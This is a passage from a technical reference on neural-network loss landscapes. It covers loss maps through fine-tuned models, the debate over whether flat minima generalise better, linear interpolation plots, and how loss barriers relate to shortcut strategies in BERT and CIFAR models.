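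The map also needs a centre and a range. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) centres it on the mean of the three models and runs both axes from −R to R. Here the mean is (1.67, 1.15) and θ2 lies 2.31 above it, so R = 3 leaves a reasonable margin. With 25 values on each axis, the map requires evaluating 625 networks, about twenty times as many as a 30-point line. The models usually fall between grid points, where the drawing program only estimates the loss, so it helps to evaluate them and their average separately and print the results on the map.

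### Contours, range and spacing

Two correct maps of the same losses can seem to show one basin or two, depending on the contour levels. Suppose the training loss is 0.01 at both models, 0.04 halfway between them and 2.5 at the edge of the map. With linear contours at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, both models are inside one ring, with no contour between them, and seem to share a flat basin. With logarithmic contours at 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and so on, each model has its own ring and they seem to be in separate basins. Logarithmic contours are better for finding small barriers, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 may not change any predictions. Maps with different kinds of contours, like those Wortsman and colleagues drew for moderate and high learning rates, can't be compared by eye.

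The range of the axes matters just as much. The loss (w² − 1)²/4 from the previous section has minima at −1 and 1, with a hill of height 0.25 between them:

| Range of w | Highest loss on the plot | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 56 | One wide bowl, because the hill takes up 0.4% of the height |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.39 | Two valleys with a large hill between them |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.05 | One small bowl |

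A coarse grid can miss an entire basin. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) measured test loss at 100 evenly spaced points on the line from a ResNet-50's random starting weights to its trained weights. The loss fell only at the last point, so the whole drop happened within the final hundredth of the line, and a 25-point grid would have shown it as a gentle slope. Such a narrow basin is less likely with fine-tuned models because they are much closer to their starting weights, but checking for one by halving the spacing along the most important lines takes little extra compute.

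### What a slice establishes and what it leaves out

A map shows the loss or error of the networks at its grid points on the chosen dataset. If the grid is fine enough, it also shows whether there is a barrier on the straight line between the two models. Unlike a plot along that line, it can reveal a network elsewhere in the plane that does better than any mixture of the two.

Conclusions about the full surface need more care, because a two-dimensional map of a model with 100 million weights leaves out the other 99,999,998 directions. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) explain that the curvature on a map drawn along random directions is a weighted average of the curvatures of the full surface. For example, if a surface has a curvature of 1 in 900 directions and −5 in another 100, the average is 0.4, so a typical random slice looks like a bowl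 even though the loss falls in a tenth of the directions. A map that looks convex therefore doesn't prove that the full surface is, although a ridge on the map is enough to rule it out. Li and colleagues checked their own maps by computing the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues at each point, which few papers that print such maps do. Where the map of a DenseNet looked convex, the negative curvature was less than 1% of the positive curvature over a large region.

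The person drawing the map also chooses the directions. A random direction is almost at right angles to any given displacement. The expected size of the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.00025 for 10 million weights. If fine-tuning moved a model by 10 units, a random axis would show only about 0.0025 units of that movement. Random directions can therefore show the surroundings of one model, but they show almost nothing about where a second model lies. Li and colleagues point out that if one axis runs from the starting weights to the solution and the other is random, any training run looks like a straight line, because the random axis shows almost none of its turns.

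Marking a third fine-tuned model on the map can mislead in the same way. In the worked example, suppose the third model's displacement is (2, 1) within the plane plus 4 units perpendicular to it. Its dot lands close to the average of the other two models, but the model itself is 4 units from the plane, so the contour at the dot gives the loss of a different network.

A barrier on the map doesn't rule out a low-loss path around it. Besides the curved paths found by Garipov's and Draxler's groups, *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a proof by Nguyen that, under certain assumptions, all the weights with a loss below any given level form one connected region. The assumptions matter, since the two-neuron network in the previous section had zero-loss solutions in separate pieces. Ordinary training can also follow a route that the straight line misses. Frankle saved the weights of a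 VGG-16 and a ResNet-20 after about 16 of 62,560 training steps. The straight line from these weights to the final ones already crossed a barrier, yet SGD still got from one to the other.

A map of the training loss can look the same for models that generalise well and models that generalise badly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained three networks on handwritten digits, one on all 60,000 training images, one on 10% of them and one on 1%. All three looked like good minima on a map of the loss over the 1% subset, but their test accuracies differed, and the network trained on the most data was the most accurate. When the map was redrawn using all the training images, only that network was still at a minimum.

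### The original case for flat minima

The usual argument for flatness starts from the idea that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 2, the test loss of the trained model rises by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. With a curvature of 200, it rises by 1. The loss on new data would therefore rise less for a model at a flat minimum.

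Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, gave this idea its best-known experimental support. They trained six networks with Adam from five random starts each, using either batches of 256 examples or batches of 10% of the training data. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution x for the highest training loss f:

sharpness = 100 · [max f in the box − f(x)] / [1 + f(x)].

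The box allows a weight w to change by up to ε(|w| + 1), and the table uses their results for ε = 0.001.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
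| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In every row, large batches gave a sharper and less accurate model. Keskar and colleagues also plotted the loss along the line through each pair of solutions, from α = −1 to α = 2. The valley around the large-batch solution was much narrower.

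The larger rise in sharpness didn't come with the larger loss of accuracy, though. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 150-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the deep CIFAR-100 network got about 33 times sharper and lost 5.3 points. Changing the batch size changes much else about training, so the table can't show that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. Keskar and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training both narrowed the accuracy gap between large-batch and small-batch training, but the large-batch solutions were still relatively sharp.

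### The rescaling objection

A year later, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that the curvature of a ReLU network's loss can be changed at will without changing the network's predictions. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs b·ReLU(a·x), with a positive. Multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every input. If the network is trained on one example, with input 1, target 1 and loss ½(ab − 1)², then every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, and the largest curvature at that pair is a² + b².

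| a | b | Output for a positive input x | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | x | 4.25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 | 0.5 |

All three rows give the same function, so they generalise equally well, but the last is fifty times sharper than the first. In a full two-layer network, multiplying the first layer by c and dividing the second by c divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by c² and multiplies the second layer's block by c². Dinh and colleagues used this to prove that every minimum with nonzero curvature has arbitrarily sharp counterparts that compute the same function. They also proved that the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by that measure.

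The box that Keskar and colleagues used has a milder form of the same problem. A weight of 1 can change by 0.002, or 0.2% of its size, while a weight of 0.01 can change by about 0.001, or 10%. Networks with small weights are therefore perturbed more relative to their size. Dinh and colleagues couldn't construct a counterexample for another version of the measure, which searches only a random subspace.

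Their proof shows that raw curvature can't determine how well a network generalises, but not that training ever reaches the badly scaled copies. For example, with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20, so a run could settle at either of the first two rows in the table but not at the third. Raw curvature depends partly on the learning rate, which could make it correlate with test accuracy in some experiments and not in others.

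Rescaling can also create a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks. The average of the first and last networks in the table has a = 5.5 and b = 0.55, so it turns an input of 1 into 3.03 and has a loss of 2.05. Copies of one pretrained model start with the same scaling, so they should mostly avoid this problem.

### Filter normalisation

Li and colleagues showed that the scale of the weights distorts the kind of loss plot used in published work. They trained VGG-9 networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 or 8,192 and plotted the loss on the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as Keskar and colleagues had found. With weight decay, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, although the small-batch model was more accurate in both cases.

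Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and small batches mean many more steps per epoch, so the small-batch model ended up with smaller weights. Moving a fixed distance in weight space changes small weights by a larger proportion, which made the small-batch model's minimum look sharper. This apparent sharpness came from the scale of the weights, which does not affect the predictions because batch normalisation cancels it.

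Their remedy is to scale each random direction to fit the network. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel, or, in a fully connected layer, the weights that feed one neuron. For filter j of layer i, with weights θᵢⱼ and random direction dᵢⱼ, the replacement is

dᵢⱼ → (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖.

A step of 0.1 on the axis then changes every filter by 10% of its own length. In the two-weight example, the direction (1, 1) becomes (a, b), and for an input of 1, a step of r gives an output of a(1 + r) · b(1 + r) = (1 + r)². This output is the same for all three rows of the table, so their plots are identical.

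With this correction, the large-batch VGG-9 solutions looked only slightly sharper than the small-batch ones. Normalising whole layers instead of filters worked less well. Li and colleagues concluded that sharpness in the normalised plots correlates well with higher test error. But they judged sharpness by eye on a modest number of networks, all trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and many of them also differed in depth, width or skip connections.

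Filter normalisation doesn't apply to the plane through three models, because with rescaled axes the plane would no longer pass through all three. That plane shows how particular models relate to each other. To compare how flat the loss is around two models, we can plot each one along filter-normalised random directions, with the same range and the same contour levels.

### Tests on fine-tuned and larger models

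In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured how sharpness correlates with generalisation across hundreds of models, rather than judging by eye. Their main measure, adaptive sharpness, lets each weight change in proportion to its size, so the rescaling in the table above doesn't affect the measure. They also tried dividing a network's output scores by their spread, because a classifier can lower both its loss and its sharpness just by making all its scores larger.

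They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower. A τ of 1 means the flatter model always has the lower test error, and a τ of 0 means flatness predicts which model does better no more accurately than chance.

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet | Correlation near zero or negative |
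| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on three altered test sets |
| 50 BERT text models fine-tuned with different seeds | τ of at most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Strong correlation among models with the same augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version of the measure |
| 200 small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | No strong positive correlation even among similar models; −0.68 overall for one version |

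The CLIP row is the most relevant to averaging because its models come from Wortsman and colleagues' random search. Higher fine-tuning learning rates gave flatter models but also changed CLIP's original features more, which worsened performance on the altered test sets. Sharpness reflected the learning rate, which can help or harm depending on the task.

The BERT models are a cleaner test because they differed only in their seed. Their error rates on one set of trick sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%, so there were large differences to predict. A τ of 0.04 means that the flatter of two models did better about 52% of the time.

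Large models often stop training before they reach a minimum, at points where the slope of the loss can outweigh its curvature, which may explain these results. Andriushchenko and colleagues included the CIFAR-10 experiments partly for this reason and kept only networks with a training error of 1% or less. The overall correlation was still unreliable.

They also used a simple model to show why no single measure of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. In a linear predictor whose coefficients β are each the product of two weights, one version of average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the matching worst-case version equals the largest of them. For example, β = (1, 0, 0) looks flatter than β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) on the average-case measure (1 versus 1.2) but sharper on the worst-case measure (1 versus 0.4). Which one generalises better depends on whether the true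 relationship involves one input or all three, and we can't tell that from the shape of the loss.

### Newer evidence on both sides

Defenders of flatness reply that the measures still miss some symmetries. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that this explains the weak correlations between sharpness and generalisation in transformers. Adaptive sharpness corrects for simple rescaling, but not for the invertible matrices that can transform an attention head's weights without changing what the head computes. The paper therefore defines sharpness on a quotient space, in which all weight settings related by these symmetries count as one point.

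*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes work on grokking, in which a network does well on test data only long after it has fitted the training data. When researchers steered networks away from flat solutions, as judged by a measure that corrects for rescaling, the networks took much longer to do well on test data. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed flatness deliberately, although grokking is an unusual kind of training.

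Fan and colleagues, however, found that greater flatness, by the same measure, can accompany either better or worse generalisation. They moved away from each solution in 500 random, filter-scaled directions until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region. When they varied the batch size, larger volumes went with higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would predict. When they varied the amount of training data and measured volume using the loss on a small dataset, the networks trained only on that dataset had the largest volumes and the lowest test accuracy, while networks trained on more data were sharper and much more accurate.

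Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set also produced sharp solutions, and those generalised badly. So sharp regions contain both very good and very bad models. Fan and colleagues suggest that the bad ones are far more common, which would explain why flat solutions often seem to generalise better. Their result applies only indirectly to two models fine-tuned on the same data, because it depends on comparing models trained on different amounts of data.

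Theoretical results are similarly mixed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three situations among two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and algorithms that optimise for flatness find models that generalise badly too. In the third, some of the flattest models also generalise badly, but the algorithms find ones that generalise well, so something besides flatness must be helping.

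*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that one family of guarantees covers only a few kinds of small network and is still sensitive to rescaling. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) removes the sensitivity to rescaling by measuring curvature on a quotient space. The proof first shows that if SGD with learning rate η and batch size B is stable at a solution, the sum of the curvatures there is at most 2B/η. Low curvature then limits how much the output changes when a training input changes slightly, and this limits the test error if the training examples cover the possible inputs densely enough.

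For a learning rate of 0.1, the upper bound on curvature is 20 with single-example batches and 300 with batches of 15, so the guaranteed limit on curvature is lower when training is noisier. Miyagawa checked this bound on a network with 10 hidden neurons and 25 training examples. SGD was stable for 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the bound held for all 11. The check didn't measure test error. The theorem also assumes squared loss, a single output and a perfect fit to the training data, none of which holds exactly in ordinary fine-tuning of a classifier.

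*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle but favours the view that flatter solutions generalise better. It argues that gradient descent on the full dataset raises the curvature to about 2/η, while noise from small batches keeps it lower. This explains well why SGD finds flatter solutions than full-batch training, but it leaves open whether flatness is the reason those solutions generalise. For fine-tuned models, the measurements by Andriushchenko and colleagues are still the most direct evidence on that question.

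### Lines from the starting weights to the solution

A different kind of plot follows the loss from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. People have often read a smooth descent on this line as a sign that the task is easy to optimise. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the line predicts test accuracy. One experiment trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from random weights at three constant learning rates, with ten runs at each:

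| Learning rate | Test loss on the line | Test accuracy | Distance moved, relative to the length of the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Falls steadily | Lower | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | Doesn't fall steadily | Highest | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | Falls steadily | Lower | 0.22 |

The best models had the least smooth loss curves along the path. The distance the networks moved during training doesn't explain the shape either, because those trained at a learning rate of 0.1 moved farthest and had a smooth curve. Vlaar and Frankle call the shape at a learning rate of 0.01 a barrier in their discussion and a plateau in their summary table, so the safest description is only that the loss didn't fall steadily.

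In Vlaar and Frankle's other experiments, a smooth line did not consistently go with better or worse accuracy. The line was smooth both when pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy and when training on only part of CIFAR-10 lowered it. In some runs without weight decay, the line had a clear barrier, and Vlaar and Frankle restarted training from the network at its peak. The restarted networks reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 90.0% from random weights, even though they started at a higher loss.

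Part of the curve's shape may come from batch normalisation. Vlaar and Frankle interpolated the stored means and variances along with the weights, and found that these statistics largely determined the curve's shape for the block of layers they examined. Without batch normalisation, the loss often fell steadily along the line for ResNet and VGG. Some of the humps and plateaus might therefore disappear if the statistics were recomputed at every point.

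Vlaar and Frankle's result applies only partly to a line between two fine-tuned models. Their line starts at an untrained network, so the curve has to descend from chance level, whereas a line between fine-tuned models has a trained model at both ends. The closest match to their line on the map is the line from θ0 to θ1. Their pretrained networks gave a steady descent there, so the result gives no reason to expect a hump at a learning rate of 0.01 or any other rate. The pattern of rates in the table is not a sound basis for choosing a fine-tuning rate.

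The general warning still applies. In the MultiBERT results and the CLIP sweeps, the fine-tuned models that averaged most easily weren't always the most accurate.

### Which inferences hold

These inferences are sound, provided the grid is fine enough and the normalisation statistics are fresh:

- If the test error rises above the chord on the line between two models, they have a barrier on that data.
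- If the test error stays flat along the whole line, any mixture on it should do about as well as the endpoints on similar data.
- If a network elsewhere in the plane has a clearly lower validation error than both models, it is a real candidate for use.
- If the map has a ridge, the full loss surface isn't convex.

These are not:

- "The line is flat, so the models are good." Two poor models can have a flat line between them.
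- "There is a barrier, so one of the models must be bad." Both can be accurate, and they can even compute the same function.
- "There is a ridge on the map, so no low-loss path joins the models." A path may leave the plane.
- "The basin looks round, so the loss rises in every direction." The map covers two directions.
- "This model's contours are wider, so it will generalise better." The width depends on the scale of the weights and the range of the axes, and even corrected measures have predicted little in fine-tuned models.
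- "The training loss is equally low at both models, so they are equally good." Only held-out data can show that.
- "The loss falls smoothly from the pretrained weights, so the learning rate was well chosen." Smooth lines occur with good and bad rates alike.

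## What to conclude when a barrier appears between two accurate models

A barrier between two accurate models is a good reason to test both on unusual inputs, because they may rely on different features of the data. The barrier doesn't prove this, since it can also come from a faulty measurement, mismatched output heads or reordered neurons. Two models with no barrier between them can also rely on different features. The main evidence for a link between barriers and features comes from text classifiers that fell into separate groups and from image classifiers trained on pictures with a planted shortcut.

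### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied 248 fine-tuned copies of BERT, all from the same pretrained weights. The copies covered three tasks:

- MNLI asks whether one sentence implies another (100 runs, which an earlier group had trained).
- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing (100 runs).
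- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (48 runs).

Every run had a learning rate of 2·10⁻⁵. The MNLI and QQP runs lasted three epochs and differed only in their seed, which set the order of the data and the random starting weights of the output head. The CoLA runs lasted six epochs and differed only in the order of the data.

Models that do equally well on MNLI can score very differently on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't imply "The dog scared the cat", but a model using this shortcut will predict that it does. Juneja and colleagues scored the models only on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that always uses it scores 0%.

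They first took the five MNLI models that scored best on this test and the five that scored worst. The best models were well connected to each other, and so were the worst. But the loss on ordinary MNLI data had a clear barrier between a good model and a bad one.

To group all the models, they needed a measure that would also catch a hump between two dips. They defined the convexity gap as the largest loss barrier on any part of the line:

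CG(θ1, θ2) = max over β and γ of B(θ(β), θ(γ)),

where B is the barrier above the chord between the models at α = β and α = γ. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The chord between the endpoints is at 0.50 throughout, so the usual barrier is zero. Between the two dips the chord is at 0.40, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

Juneja and colleagues estimated the gap for each pair of models by testing 11 mixtures of the two on the same 512 examples. They then used spectral clustering, which treats the models as a network with stronger links between pairs that have smaller gaps, and cuts the network where the links are weakest. No model changed clusters when they halved the number of examples.

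The table gives the two clusters' average scores on each task. The score is F1 for QQP and the Matthews correlation for CoLA. Both equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Task | Ordinary data, larger cluster | Ordinary data, smaller cluster | Diagnostic data, larger cluster | Diagnostic data, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
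| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the 12 models in the smaller cluster were only half a point less accurate than those in the larger cluster on ordinary data, but 20 points less accurate on the word-overlap test. The QQP clusters differed much less on their diagnostic set, which contains questions with rearranged words. On CoLA, a single model accounted for all the substantial gaps, and it was the best of the 48 on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

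### What separates the clusters

Juneja and colleagues concluded that the larger MNLI cluster uses sentence structure and the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Part of their evidence is another HANS test, in which the second sentence is a complete phrase from the first. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't imply "The dog barked". Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on this test, which may mean they rely less on phrases. But every word of the second sentence is also in the first, so a strict bag-of-words model would fail this test too, and the label fits the smaller cluster only loosely.

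The two strategies may also share many of the same components. In *The Heuristic Core* (2024), removing one attention head from a fine-tuned BERT cut performance on one type of HANS sentence by more than 40%, and removing three caused accuracy on unusual data to collapse. The paper concludes that the heads responsible for more complex behaviour depend on a core of heads that compute simple heuristics. A model that does well on HANS may therefore have added to the word-overlap shortcut instead of replacing it.

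A simpler explanation for the clusters is that one contains slightly better models. The MNLI clusters' averages differ by 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster on ordinary data and 1.9 on HANS. For QQP the figures are 7.0 and 2.4. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but favour a difference in strategy for MNLI, partly because the clusters overlap less on HANS and the weaker models do better on the phrase test. Their reading is reasonable for MNLI, but general quality explains the QQP clusters at least as well. However, the team measured both the gaps and ordinary performance on the same validation data, which could exaggerate the link between them.

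### Whether the learning rate explains the clusters

All the BERT runs on a task used the same learning rate, so the seed rather than the learning rate must have caused different models to end up in different clusters. The rate could still affect how often runs end up in the smaller cluster, but Juneja and colleagues didn't vary it, so we can't tell from their results whether a rate of 10⁻⁵ would have produced only one cluster.

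Training length also matters. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses the same model, task, learning rate and number of epochs (three), and reports that training for more than ten epochs significantly improves HANS performance. Low scores after three epochs may therefore partly reflect unfinished training. Juneja and colleagues argue against this, citing QQP runs that they measured at three stages. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those well inside the smaller one became more separate as training continued. Those runs lasted only three epochs, so they don't show that a model would stay in the smaller cluster through a much longer run.

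The random output heads probably account for a large part of the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, the convexity gaps on MNLI became much smaller and the clear clusters disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. Training the head alone is a convex problem, so every run begins full fine-tuning with a similar head. But HANS scores changed only slightly. If the barriers reliably indicated a model's strategy, removing most of them should have changed the scores more.

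Mismatched heads can't be the whole explanation either. The CoLA models all began with the same head, and one still ended up disconnected from the rest. Kwok and colleagues' BERT copies also had the same head, and the same learning rate of 2·10⁻⁵, yet one small change separated them. That 2025 experiment doesn't test whether the disconnected models use different strategies, because the team compared weights, losses and internal features, but not answers to diagnostic questions like those in HANS.

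Juneja and colleagues also studied RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. The barriers between its fine-tuned copies were about the same size as those between BERT's, but the copies didn't form clear clusters. They also did significantly better on the word-overlap test. A barrier between two models therefore doesn't mean that they belong to two distinct groups.

### Images with a planted shortcut

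Lubana and colleagues tested the link between barriers and strategies more directly by planting a shortcut in the training data. They needed a definition of when two models work in the same way, and they based it on changes to the input. Suppose each image has separate attributes, such as the object's shape and the background. A model is invariant to attribute i if replacing that attribute with a random value leaves its average loss unchanged:

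L(θ; original images) = average over random values of attribute i of L(θ; changed images).

Let I(θ) be the set of attributes to which the model with parameters θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if I(θ1) = I(θ2). For example, two models that ignore the background but depend on shape are similar, while a model that depends only on the background is dissimilar to both.

Despite its name, this definition concerns behaviour and not internal computation, so two models with the same invariances count as similar even if their circuits differ. The definition is also all-or-nothing, so a model that relies almost entirely on shape and one that relies almost entirely on background count as similar if each is even slightly sensitive to the other attribute. The result also depends on which attributes the experimenter thinks to change.

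For the main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that gave away the class. They varied the share of training images that had this cue. A network trained on such images tends to learn the box's position because that is easier than recognising the object. Four versions of the test images then show what a trained model uses:

- no box
- a box in the position for the correct class
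- a box in a random position
- a box in its original position, but on a randomly chosen image

In the last version, the correct answer is the class the box indicates. A model that follows the box scores close to 100%, and one that ignores it scores about 10%, the same as guessing.

Researchers trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with boxes, fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without boxes, and tested the line between each pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. With a small or medium learning rate, the two models were connected on images with boxes, and the fine-tuned model still followed the box. With a large rate, there was a barrier and the fine-tuned model ignored the box. The researchers aligned the networks' neurons before testing, so the results account for differences in neuron order.

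The exception was a network whose training images all had a box on them. It had learned nothing about the objects, so fine-tuning had to change which features it used, and a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. Whether a barrier appears therefore depends on both the learning rate and how useful the pretrained features are for the new task.

This line joins a pretrained model to a fine-tuned one, while a practitioner usually wants to know about two fine-tuned models. Two copies fine-tuned at a small rate would probably both keep relying on the box and be connected, so testing the line between them would not reveal the flaw they share. The experiment also doesn't show whether two copies fine-tuned at a large rate would be connected.

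### Removing the shortcut by creating a barrier

In a second experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18s on only 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives the test accuracies of the networks first trained on data in which 60% of the images had a box.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random image, original box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
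| Ordinary, rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning looks slightly better than the connectivity-based method on images without boxes, but the other columns show that the ordinary models still depend heavily on the box. A larger learning rate also reduced this dependence, but with so few images it often gave poor accuracy on normal pictures, so the team left it out of the table.

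Connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately creates a barrier between the new model and the pretrained one. It minimises the sum of three terms:

loss on images without boxes + |1 − loss on images with boxes at a random point on the line| + difference in average features.

The middle term pushes the loss on the line towards 1, which is high for a model that has fitted its data. The last term pulls together the average features of each class with and without boxes.

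Removing one term at a time shows how much the barrier contributes. The next table gives accuracy on random images with the original box (lower is better) for networks first trained with boxes on 70% of images. In the CIFAR-100 version, the box's colour and position together indicate the class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| All three terms | 8.6% | 21.2% |
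| Without the barrier term | 18.6% | 88.9% |
| Without the feature term | 8.3% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-100, almost all of the improvement came from the barrier term, but even the full method didn't completely remove the shortcut (random guessing gives 1% accuracy). On CIFAR-10, matching the features alone removed most of the dependence on the box. The results support a link between barriers and changes in strategy, but they don't show that such a change always requires a barrier.

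A barrier also doesn't show that the new strategy is better. On a third dataset, which pairs each CIFAR-10 picture with a clothing picture that indicates its class, some models trained without the feature term learned to do the opposite of what the clothing indicated. In one setting, accuracy was 71.3% without the clothing cue and 20.1% with the correct cue. The barrier term had pushed the model away from its old strategy without specifying a good replacement.

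### Does a barrier imply different mechanisms?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models with low loss can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for architectural symmetries such as neuron order, then they must be mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they have different invariances. Their experiments fit the conjecture well, but their proof doesn't establish it, even for a simple network.

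The proof considers a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is

f(x) = (1/N) · Σ ReLU(wⱼ·x).

Only the weights wⱼ are trained. The data contain several attributes that each predict the label perfectly, but some require more complicated decision boundaries. According to the theorem, if two models rely on attributes of different complexity, different neurons will be active in each, and no reordering of the neurons will connect the models. Different mechanisms would therefore imply a barrier. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Even if the theorem is true, two models with the same mechanism could still have a barrier between them.

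For this network, we can supply part of the missing argument. If the same neurons are active in both models for every training example, each ReLU behaves linearly along the line between the models, and so does the output. Since both models give the correct output, every mixture of them does too. A barrier therefore implies that the active neurons differ on at least one training example. To complete the argument, we would have to prove that models with the same invariances always have matching active neurons after some reordering. In simulations, Lubana and colleagues could connect networks that relied on the same attribute, but not networks that relied on attributes of different complexity.

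Allowing for symmetries is essential, because the two-neuron networks at the start of this reference compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues corrected only for neuron order, arguing that ordinary training rarely reaches the other equivalent solutions. This argument is less convincing for transformers, because Theus and colleagues needed a wider class of transformations to connect separately trained models. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives further theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails.

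Neuron order is unlikely to cause a barrier between copies of one pretrained model. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons within each attention head of their BERT models, but the method left them all in place. When alignment failed in ResNet-20 copies, Kwok and colleagues concluded that the networks had developed real functional differences. They also found that pairs with larger barriers had less similar internal features. This supports the conjecture, but different features aren't the same as different invariances.

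The conjecture is also hard to refute by experiment. If two models have a barrier between them but behave alike on every available test, they may still differ in some attribute that nobody has tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work arguing that research on the internal workings of neural networks should make falsifiable claims. The conjecture comes close to failing that standard. None of the 2025 and 2026 work discussed here proves or refutes the conjecture.

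### No barrier doesn't mean the same mechanism

The converse of the conjecture, that connected models must share a mechanism, is false. Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of a linear system can be mixed without raising the loss, whatever attributes they use. Suppose a linear model has one input for shape and one for background, and both always equal the label (1 or −1) in the training data. A model that uses only shape and a model that uses only background can both fit the data perfectly, and so can every model on the line between them.

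| Model | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Output when both inputs are 1 | Output when shape is 1 and background is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Every mixture of A and B fits the training data perfectly, so the training loss is flat along the line between them. But the two models give opposite answers when shape and background conflict.

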